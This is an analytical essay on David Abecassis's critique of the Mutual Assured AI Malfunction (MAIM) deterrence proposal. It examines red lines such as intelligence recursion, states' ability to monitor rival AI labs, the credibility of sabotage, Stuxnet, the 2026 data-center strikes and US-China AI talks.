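# "Refining MAIM": David Abecassis's critique of deterring superintelligence by threat of sabotage

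## What MAIM proposes and the seven conditions used to test it

In *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concluded that a prominent plan for keeping rival states from building superintelligence was unlikely to work as proposed. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under the plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any AI project that endangers their survival. Abecassis accepted this picture of the rivalry but argued that nobody had drawn a line that a rival could recognize and monitor, that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, and that the stakes were so large and uncertain that threats might not deter anyone.

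MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The essay is part of its Single Author Series, which MIRI says presents the views of the named authors rather than those of the whole institute. Abecassis had earlier studied competition between the United States and China. According to MIRI's staff page, he also has a background in commercial game design, including prototyping strategy games.

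MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called in TIME magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with signatories ready to bomb a rogue data center. Abecassis begins with that article and identifies its underlying assumption that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it, and that the interruption would prevent smarter-than-human systems. MAIM relies on the same assumption, but without a moratorium that everyone has signed.

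### The case for MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* set out MAIM in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation, to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading uncontrolled, and competitiveness, to keep the United States from falling behind.

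The three authors argue that if a country close to superintelligence keeps control of the system, it may gain military and economic strength that no other country can match. They compare the gap to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. If the country loses control, the system endangers everybody, including countries that had no part in building it. Both outcomes threaten a rival government's survival, so it has a reason to stop the project before it finishes, even if it doesn't know which outcome is likelier.

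Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, doubts the first half of this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years of validation and manufacturing between a discovery and any real-world advantage. On that view, there is no single moment when one country gains the power to impose its will on the rest. Mazarr allows that perceptions matter at least as much as the facts, since leaders who expect a sudden leap may act on that belief. Abecassis instead grants the dilemma and asks whether threats of sabotage are a good answer to it.

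Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible forms of sabotage in an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses. The lowest of its five rungs is espionage to learn what a rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next, then overt cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers. The highest rung is broader hostilities, which may threaten targets unrelated to AI. Attacks on a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to physical strikes, are called "maiming attacks".

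The idea of an escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy. The historian Lawrence Freedman recounts in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021) that "escalation" at first meant that any serious fighting between the superpowers would grow into total war. In the 1960s strategists began to describe it as a ladder, meaning that a war might expand in stages and leaders might keep control of at least the early ones. Abecassis sees two uses for the ladder in MAIM. It gives a government that suffers a small attack a chance to back down, and it lets an attacker who is unsure whether gentler methods work try them before harsher ones. But a ladder comes into play only once deterrence has begun to fail, and Freedman describes climbing it as a competition in taking risks.

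MAIM is meant both as a policy for governments to adopt and as a description of the position the leading AI powers are already in. Its proponents argue that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that no state would let a rival pull ahead without acting. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, repeated that capable nations would likely threaten pre-emptive sabotage of any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

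So MAIM is both a prediction and a policy, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. Governments might well attack each other's data centers even if the prospect of such attacks deterred nobody. Abecassis tests the policy. His main response to the prediction is to ask why, if states already have reason to act this way, nobody has seen them use threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. He leaves that question for later work. The word "imminent" in the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja suggests one answer, that no project had yet looked close enough to success.

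The policy part of MAIM consists largely of measures to keep the standoff stable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and building data centers away from cities. Agreed protocols would make a government less likely to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Transparency would let a rival distinguish ordinary AI use from a bid for dominance. A strike on a remote data center would kill fewer people, which also makes the threat of a strike more credible.

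### The nuclear parallel

The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being ruined itself. MAIM is similar up to a point, in that each power threatens the other and is vulnerable to it, and neither can seek supremacy without inviting a crippling response.

Under MAD, a country strikes back after it suffers a nuclear attack. The attack is the red line, and Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is a clear one. Under MAIM, a state has to respond before the superintelligence exists, so it strikes first, and its target is a construction and research project on the rival's own soil.

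For this reason Mazarr holds that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Freedman's history supports this. In the mid-1950s, RAND analysts showed that a well-designed first strike might destroy the victim's retaliatory weapons, which meant the balance of terror was less stable than it looked. It became more stable once both sides had forces that could survive such a strike, above all missile submarines. Nuclear peace thus came to depend on first strikes being useless, whereas MAIM depends on their being effective. A government that dispersed and hardened its data centers, the closest equivalent to putting missiles on submarines, would undermine MAIM.

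MAIM also lacks an equivalent of the second strike. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had criticized the proposal a month before Abecassis in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), which argues that a country that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the attack. A saboteur who waits too long may therefore be unable to carry out the threat. This weakens the analogy with nuclear deterrence but doesn't show that MAIM would fail, since much deterrence has worked without nuclear weapons. Abecassis based his test on the more general theory of deterrence.

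### The vocabulary of deterrence

Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), the RAND paper on which Abecassis drew, defines deterrence as discouraging someone from taking an unwanted action. Mazarr distinguishes it from compellence, which means trying to force someone to do something. The two can mix. For example, a state might use threats both to deter a rival from building superintelligence and to compel it to admit inspectors.

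Abecassis illustrates the parts of deterrence with the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. The United States is the deterrer, the state making the threat, and China is the deterred, the state it is meant to restrain. The unwanted action is a large-scale attack on the island, and the red line, the act that triggers a response, is the start of that attack. The threat is a commitment to impose consequences, in this case possible military intervention and severe economic damage. It works only if Beijing believes that the United States has both the capability, or technical means, to carry it out and the will to do so despite the harm the United States would suffer. The threat also needs potency, which means the consequences must look severe enough to Beijing to offset what it would gain by taking Taiwan.

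Taiwan is an easier case than MAIM in one respect. A fleet crossing the strait would be both the unwanted action and the crossing of the red line, and it would be hard to hide. Washington keeps its response vague under a policy of "strategic ambiguity". For MAIM, by contrast, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses but do not define the red line precisely.

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally to resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded; economic sanctions are the usual example. Mazarr reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable. Placing troops in an aggressor's path makes the defender's intent clear, but the aggressor may suspect that the defender won't carry out a punishment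 that could escalate the conflict.

MAIM begins as a strategy of denial, because maiming attacks target the AI project itself. On the top rung, where states threaten other assets, it becomes punishment. Even the denial differs from the usual kind. Mazarr writes that a capability to deny amounts to a capability to defend. A defender can wait for an attack, but a state that wants to deny its rival a superintelligence has to sabotage something in the rival's country. The good record of denial strategies may therefore apply only partly to MAIM.

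### Seven conditions and where they come from

Out of this vocabulary Abecassis makes a checklist. Deterrence succeeds when:

1. the deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterrer can monitor the red line;
3. the deterrer can communicate the red line clearly;
4. the deterred state believes in the deterrer's capability to carry out the threat;
5. it also believes in the deterrer's will to do so;
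6. the threat is potent enough to outweigh whatever the deterred state could expect to gain on balance;
7. costs and benefits have enough influence on what the deterred state does.

The last condition asks for less than perfect rationality. It is enough that leaders take consequences into account when they decide.

In Mazarr's reading, hundreds of studies point to a shorter list of three main factors: how motivated the aggressor is, how clear the defender is about what it wants to prevent and what it will do, and whether the aggressor believes the defender has the capability and will to act. Most of Abecassis's conditions come from these. He splits capability and will into separate conditions, keeps the requirement for a clear line, and turns motivation into a comparison between what the deterred state hopes to gain and what it would lose if the threat were carried out. Mazarr's list doesn't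 include responsiveness to threatened losses, but he writes at length about leaders, such as Japan's in 1941, whom desperation or wishful thinking made almost impossible to deter.

Abecassis added the requirements that the red line cover the unwanted action and that the deterrer be able to observe it. Mazarr had little need for them because his cases mostly involve armies and borders, where the forbidden act is usually visible. A laboratory can move toward superintelligence inside a building that looks like any other data center, and perhaps by more than one route, so it can do this without visibly crossing the red line.

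The checklist also omits some of Mazarr's material. He wants the defender to be clear about how it will respond as well as where its red line is, and he cites Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990 as cases where American vagueness let an aggressor believe it could get away with a quick seizure. The checklist covers only the red line. More seriously, it has no condition on reassurance, which Mazarr considers part of almost every successful strategy. A state that expects to be attacked whatever it does gains nothing by restraint. Abecassis returns to assurances and shared benefits at the end of his essay, as a subject for further research.

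The checklist also differs from its source in form. In December 2018, Mazarr presented a larger RAND study that used twelve variables, grouped under the same headings of motivation, clarity and credibility, to assess the "health" of a deterrence situation, as a summary published by the research firm NSI (2018) puts it. A checklist is easily read as pass or fail, but health is a matter of degree, which matters when a condition is only partly met. For example, NATO's forces in Europe were too weak to stop a full Soviet attack, but in Mazarr's account they helped deter one because they ruled out a quick and easy victory.

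### MAIM in the terms of the test

Abecassis takes conditions from a literature independent of MAIM, restates MAIM in that literature's terms, tests it against each condition, and then asks what would have to change for it to pass. Mazarr published his conditions seven years before MAIM existed, so he could not have chosen them to make it fail. Abecassis added other conditions when he already knew MAIM, and his verdict relies heavily on them, since he calls the lack of workable red lines the major issue. These added conditions therefore have to be justified by logic, and they mostly are. If a state can build what the deterrer forbids without crossing the red line, the threat never takes effect, and a deterrer that cannot detect a crossing cannot respond to it. Monitoring need not be perfect, though, because a government may hold back merely for fear that someone will notice.

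The restatement covers the United States and China, each trying to deter the other. Abecassis sets aside cases where only one of them makes threats, or where a third country does.

| Element | MAIM as Abecassis restates it |
|---|---|
| Unwanted action | Progress of "destabilizing AI projects", those whose new capabilities could upset the balance of power |
| Red line | No precise definition; Hendrycks's example is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs carry out fully automated AI research |
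| Threat | Maiming attacks once a rival detects such a project, in the order of the escalation ladder |
| Cost | From disruption of the project up to attacks on non-AI assets |
| Gains | From permanent dominance to escape from a rival's dominance, or from destruction by a rival's uncontrolled AI |

To define the red line, Abecassis had to look outside the paper, to a post on X in which Hendrycks gave the recursion as an example. Hendrycks said that it would likely take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. The paper's appendix does name some "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research and development. These describe what a finished system can do, which a foreign government would have to judge from a distance.

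The gains are also hard to estimate because the same project might make its owner supreme, merely make it safe from a rival, or escape control and destroy everyone, including its owner. To apply the sixth condition, a government has to weigh the threat of sabotage against gains of unknown size and the possibility of catastrophe.

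## Whether a red line can be drawn, watched and communicated

Abecassis's first three conditions are that the red line covers the forbidden act, that a rival can monitor it and that both sides understand it. The best candidate so far is Hendrycks's intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated research. Hendrycks expected this to take months and to be visible to rivals.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a laboratory that builds one AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then makes 10,000 copies of it. Together the copies design the next generation of AI, which designs the one after. The three authors distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that laboratories were already doing in 2025.

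This line has some merits. It is defined by an activity, which a spy or an inspector can in principle detect. It also marks the stage at which the authors expect the danger to become acute, because they think anyone who starts a full-throttle recursion with existing safeguards will probably lose control of it.

### How much time the line leaves

Abecassis objects that Hendrycks's line comes about as late as it could. Arms-control experts use "breakout time" for the time a state needs to get from permitted activity to a forbidden capability. Hendrycks's line permits a laboratory to let AI agents develop software on their own. Abecassis fears that the breakout time from there to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, could be short. The rival would have to notice and respond within that time, and he doubts that any government could watch closely enough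 or act fast enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered this in September 2025. They say Abecassis argues that a recursion could take "days to weeks", and reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. The main text of his essay contains no such figure. He writes only that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. He adds that "either way" the line leaves little margin for error, so a recursion of several months would answer only part of his objection. Hendrycks and Khoja also write, when explaining why a recursion is so dangerous, that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it begins research at machine speed. The two statements are compatible if "shortly" means many months, but the faster a recursion is, the more reason there is to fear it and the harder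 it is to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that a recursion might speed up AI research tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. Suppose, as an illustration that comes from neither side, that a rival government needs three months to detect the recursion, decide what to do and act. In that time the project would make as much progress as thirty months of research would have produced at the old pace. The disagreement depends on whether that is too much, and so on how far the project was from superintelligence when it crossed the line.

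| Progress still needed at the line, at the old pace | Length of the recursion at ten times that pace | Result of a three-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12 months | 9 months to spare |
| 5 years | 6 months | 3 months to spare |
| 30 months | 3 months | No time to spare |
| 1 year | About 5 weeks | About 8 weeks too late |

The response has to take less time than the recursion. The recursion's length is the time the remaining progress would take without the speedup, divided by the speedup. At a hundredfold speedup, ten years of progress would take about five weeks. If the speedup starts at tenfold and grows as the AIs improve, every recursion in the table gets shorter.

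Governments can shorten the response too. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare cyberattacks on AI projects in advance, so acting might take only days. Detecting and deciding look slower, since leaders would have to attack a nuclear power based on an intelligence report. Moving up the escalation ladder also takes time. A government that tries covert sabotage first, and waits to see whether it worked before doing anything harsher, may use up much of a short recursion.

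### Approaching the line in small steps

A project can also approach the red line through steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis mentions Ukraine and Taiwan as places where deterrers already face it. He expects AI's usefulness to AI researchers to increase smoothly. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney raise the same problem, asking how much gradual progress by the United States would be too much for China.

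The word "fully" in the definition makes this worse. Suppose AIs do nine-tenths of a laboratory's research at 100 times human pace, people do the remaining tenth at the old pace, and each part has to wait for the other. The laboratory then works about nine times as fast as before, nearly the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine for a recursion. But it hasn't crossed the line, because people still do a tenth of the work. If the line permits most of what makes the forbidden activity dangerous, it does badly on Abecassis's first condition.

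However, the same numbers give the line some support. The speedup jumps from ninefold to a hundredfold when people hand over the last tenth of the work, at least if the laboratory has enough chips to run the experiments, so full automation might be a real threshold. But a foreign government would have trouble telling when a laboratory reached it. Writing code is only part of research, so if the laboratory announced that AI wrote 95% of its code, the government still wouldn't know whether people chose the experiments, or whether waiting for their choices slowed the research. A laboratory could also keep five people to approve the AIs' plans each week and truthfully deny that its research was fully automated.

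### Drawing the line at capabilities

An earlier red line would leave more time. Abecassis considers forbidding the development of AI that could run a recursion, whether or not anyone uses it that way, and finds several difficulties with this.

AI capabilities tend to improve together. Much of AI research is programming, so a company that builds a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher, even if it doesn't intend to. A red line that covered dangerous models would also cover commercial ones like this. Abecassis points out that this fits poorly with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which seems to promise that countries can benefit from safe AI progress without provoking each other. If the line has to be that broad, states would have to give up much of that progress.

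Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Abecassis gives the example of skill at finding software vulnerabilities, which companies have not been able to forecast from one model to the next. A government trying to stay within the red line might therefore cross it by accident, and its rival would have to decide whether to punish it for that.

Capabilities also keep growing after the main training run ends. Developers can train a model further on particular tasks, or give it "scaffolding", which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and divide work among copies of itself. An inspector might find a model harmless in March, but by June it might do much more, without another large training run for anyone to notice. Abecassis adds that even developers can't entirely foresee these gains early in the process.

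A foreign government faces all these problems with less information. It may have to judge a project from intercepted messages in which engineers boast, complain or disagree about how good their model is.

These arguments count more against a line at capabilities than against Hendrycks's line at a recursion, because a recursion is something a laboratory does, while a capability is something a model might be able to do. But Hendrycks's line, though fairly definite, may leave too little time to act. A line at capabilities leaves more time but is hard to separate from ordinary AI development. This trade-off applies only to lines within AI research itself, and Abecassis proposes drawing the line at chips and computing power instead.

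### What a rival can see

Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly confident about espionage, writing that a spy could get into most AI companies through one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service. But they list surveilling rival AI projects and defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, meaning open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle. They also worry that a state might attack a data center that was only running consumer services.

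The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), centers on the difficulty of observing a rival. It appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Arnold distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China is racing ahead and sabotage what is actually a national cloud-computing program. In a missed signal, American spies could fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China could reach superintelligence first.

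Arnold thinks both mistakes are likely because governments watch the wrong things. Chips, data centers and computing power are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 by performing well at a much lower cost than American models. This is good evidence that a government can miss an important advance, but weaker evidence that it would miss a recursion, which Hendrycks describes as needing enough chips to run thousands of AIs at once.

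Work on advanced AI is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He judges that China can monitor its rival more easily than the United States can, since security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have close ties to a state that places few limits on its own counterintelligence. But Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which shows outsiders some of what they can do. If Arnold is right, China might meet the monitoring condition when the United States doesn't, and a system that both sides called mutual would mainly restrain the United States.

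Arnold notes that a spy inside a laboratory to monitor its progress can also steal its research, and the laboratory's government can't easily tell monitoring from theft. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its progress or release false information about it. If the rival detects the deception, it will trust even true reassurances less.

If a government acts on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer real projects but attack more harmless ones. Only better information can reduce both kinds of mistake. Arnold fears that the enormous harm a missed signal could cause will push governments to attack early, and that each side will know this about the other and want to strike first. Holding back would then no longer protect a state from attack.

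Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the dangers Arnold describes come with any race to superintelligence. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, they argue, and MAIM offers ways to make this less likely, such as inspections and agreed escalation ladders. This is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM removes it, since the inspections it relies on don't yet exist. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a laboratory's code and report only whether it was obeying the rules, without revealing its secrets, but they call the idea speculative.

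### Threats for transparency, transparency for threats

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of a maiming attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on espionage alone. Abecassis finds this circular. The state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, and therefore when to carry out the threat, but it gets inspections only if the threat has already worked.

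Abecassis sees one way out, which is for the deterring state to threaten things it can see, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail, though the deterring state might have no better option short of war. That state would also have to check very carefully anything the rival disclosed under such pressure.

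Abecassis doesn't discuss a milder way out of this circle. Espionage gives a state some information, even if not enough, and its rival can't be sure how much. A rival that is doing nothing forbidden may then let inspectors into a few sites to avoid a mistaken attack, and what they learn makes the next threat more precise. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest something similar when they write that deterrence can begin with what each nation can do by itself and grow into international verification. The circle would therefore make MAIM weak at first, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it from starting.

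Evidence of a rival's intentions might stay weak for a long time, though. A government can have innocent reasons to refuse inspectors, such as protecting trade secrets or military work, so its refusal reveals little. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival that fortifies its projects and rejects negotiation, even after limited attacks, would make its hostile intentions clear. But a government that had just been attacked might do the same in self-defense.

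### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. They add that laws often use words like "reasonable", which constrain people without being precisely defined. But they agree that a threat to sabotage any project that reached "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to influence anyone.

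They are right that a vague line can still deter, and American policy on Taiwan is vague too. But in both cases the vagueness concerns how much harm would bring a response, or what the response would be, while the event is easy to see. A blackout across half a country is obvious, whereas a laboratory might look the same the day after it handed the last of its research to AIs. The cyberattack example therefore supports MAIM on Abecassis's third condition, communication, but does little to support it on his second, monitoring. It is also hard to know why an attack never happened. Rivals may have spared the grid because they feared American nuclear weapons, or because they had no reason to start a war.

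Vagueness also helps a rival that advances in small steps. A threat against a catastrophic cyberattack can succeed without preventing every small intrusion, but MAIM has to prevent small steps from adding up, and a rival that doesn't know where the line is can keep taking them and see what happens. Hendrycks and Khoja would respond with early, limited sabotage, which they describe as a message that the rival has crossed a line. That works only if the rival notices the sabotage and understands its purpose. Covert attacks that look like ordinary technical faults, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend because they leave few signs, would be a poor way to send that message.

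Hendrycks and Khoja's better argument is that red lines can improve. States can begin with a vague line, then explain in detailed talks how they would respond to particular developments. A comment under Wildeford's article, apparently by a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, likewise expects red lines to evolve through official and unofficial talks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, the same transparency measures could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. Here they concede a good part of Abecassis's point, and the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a late, vague line is a useful place to start.

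### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This might help a little with monitoring, although officials in such talks learn mostly what the other side chooses to tell them.

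In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would tell the other, and the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

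Such a channel could prevent some of Arnold's false alarms. If American analysts mistook a Chinese cloud-computing program for a bid for dominance, Washington could ask about the program before acting. The channel would help much less with missed signals, because a government whose recursion was going well would have no ordinary incident to report and every reason not to use the channel.

The September agreement may have made the vocabulary less clear. According to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. *Urgent* (2026), a short account of the same agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses the term "AI". If "super intelligence" covers every chatbot, a rival warned not to build superintelligence no longer knows what to avoid.

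Washington has also limited where the talks may lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Two countries could agree to inspect each other's laboratories without global regulation, but nothing in these statements suggests that Washington wants Chinese inspectors in American laboratories.

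The clearest line to come out of the Shenzhen meeting limits how armed forces use AI, not how countries research it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country could keep that promise and still hand all of its AI research over to AIs.

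## Whether the threat of sabotage is credible and large enough

Even if the United States and China had a red line that both could see and understand, the threat behind it would work only if Abecassis's last four conditions were also met. A state must believe that its rival is able to sabotage its project and willing to do so. The expected harm must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and its leaders must take that comparison into account.

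### Delay or denial

MAIM relies first on denial, in which a state holds back because it expects sabotage to make its project fail. Abecassis thinks sabotage would more likely delay the project. An attacker might interfere with a model during training, but developers track performance closely then and can return to a version saved before the damage. If they took three weeks to notice, they would lose about three weeks' work. Malicious software might instead destroy the chips. But the chips may be of several kinds, in many places and under different owners, so the attack would probably miss many of them, and operators could stop it by cutting the power. Missiles and drones would also have trouble reaching enough of the hardware.

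Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are vulnerable for now. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer needs to stay competitive.

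A laboratory that has lost its data centers can't do much with a saved version of its model. Abecassis's argument therefore depends on the hardware being spread out, while his critics' argument depends on it being concentrated. Neither essay gives figures. Wildeford and Delaney thought AI development was becoming less tied to particular sites. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), lists the counterargument that computing power is "currently very centralized" and fairly easy to sabotage.

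### What Stuxnet did

The only number Abecassis gives on sabotage is that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. This matches an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), the institute believed the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant.

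The count comes from an earlier paper by the same institute, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* In it, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred from international inspectors' quarterly reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when the plant held at most 8,692. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable but not certain explanation, since this type of centrifuge often broke anyway.

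The 11% is a share of all the centrifuges in the plant, and nobody outside knew how many of those the worm could have reached. The analysts couldn't confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet targeted, and they thought whole sections might have lacked it. The obvious damage was in one section of 2,952 centrifuges. If the worm could reach only that section, it destroyed about a third of its possible targets. It also hid its presence, so its makers may have wanted to break a limited number of machines without anyone finding out why. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an open attack could do.

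Later events support Abecassis better. Iran replaced broken machines, and its output of low-enriched uranium rose during the months when the damage appeared. The institute concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion without slowing the buildup of uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear program. After the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, American officials said the strikes had delayed the program by around two years, while a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months.

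### When a delay is enough

MAIM may only need to cause a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a regime that is easier to verify. A rival also fears the gap between its AI and the leader's more than the level either has reached. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. With a lead that short, sabotage that delayed the leader by six months could deny it a monopoly without ending its project. One of MAIM's defenders, commenting under their article, counts stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack because theft narrows the gap.

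This is a good answer to the argument about saved versions, but it assumes that only the leader suffers. Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides then carried on more slowly, and if they slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

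Abecassis calls the games a limited sample and doesn't say how many he has in mind. The rules of an exercise, or the people running it, also determine how much harm an attack does, so the games can't show whether real sabotage would stop a project. They are better evidence of how people behave under pressure. On that point they count somewhat against MAIM, because the players kept building despite the sabotage.

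Theft also leaves two countries with a dangerous system instead of one. This may reassure the thief about its rival, but it does nothing to prevent a loss of control.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

When Abecassis wrote, physical attacks on large data centers were hypothetical. Fortune (2026) reported that on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. More than six months later, one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI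 nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukrainian drones took out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. A strike the same month knocked out parts of Russia's largest data center, a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

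These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centers are vulnerable. Drones disabled two of a wealthy company's sites for half a year, far longer than it takes to restore a saved model. But Amazon also told its customers to move their data to other regions, the kind of workaround Abecassis expects. An AI laboratory could do the same only if it had enough chips elsewhere. That gets harder as sites grow, and the Emirates have planned a 5-gigawatt complex, about eighty times the size of the one in Kaluga.

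The attacks also give every owner of a data center an ordinary reason to protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as costly and, if a state also rejects negotiation, as a sign of hostile intent. But after the Gulf strikes, a government could put air defenses around a data center just because it expected drone attacks. Since hardening undermines MAIM, Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can rely on cyberattacks instead of bombing, but few governments are likely to find that attractive.

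Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's critics at RAND and a co-author of the RAND commentary of March 2025, has since proposed with David Frelinger making the AI ecosystem more resilient in order to deter conflict. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If Washington took their advice, Beijing would have less reason to believe that its sabotage could work.

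### Whether a government would dare

A missile strike on an American or Chinese data center would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. Abecassis notes that overt attacks risk diplomatic damage and escalation, so the threatened state has reason to doubt that its rival would launch one. Delaney adds that the United States probably couldn't tell whether an incoming long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Chinese leaders might therefore fear that even a limited strike would start a nuclear war.

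Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can deter maiming attacks just as its rival tries to deter its AI project. It can threaten massive retaliation, or protect its data centers so well that an attack looks pointless. They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

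Hendrycks and Khoja used much the same American threat as evidence that deterrence can work without precise red lines. But if that threat has protected the power grid, it may also protect American data centers by deterring the cyberattacks MAIM relies on. They could answer that China gains little from blacking out American cities in peacetime but might save its government by stopping a superintelligence. Delaney likewise expects China to take large risks to protect its sovereignty. But he also notes that China might count on catching up quickly, perhaps by stealing models, and see no need to attack.

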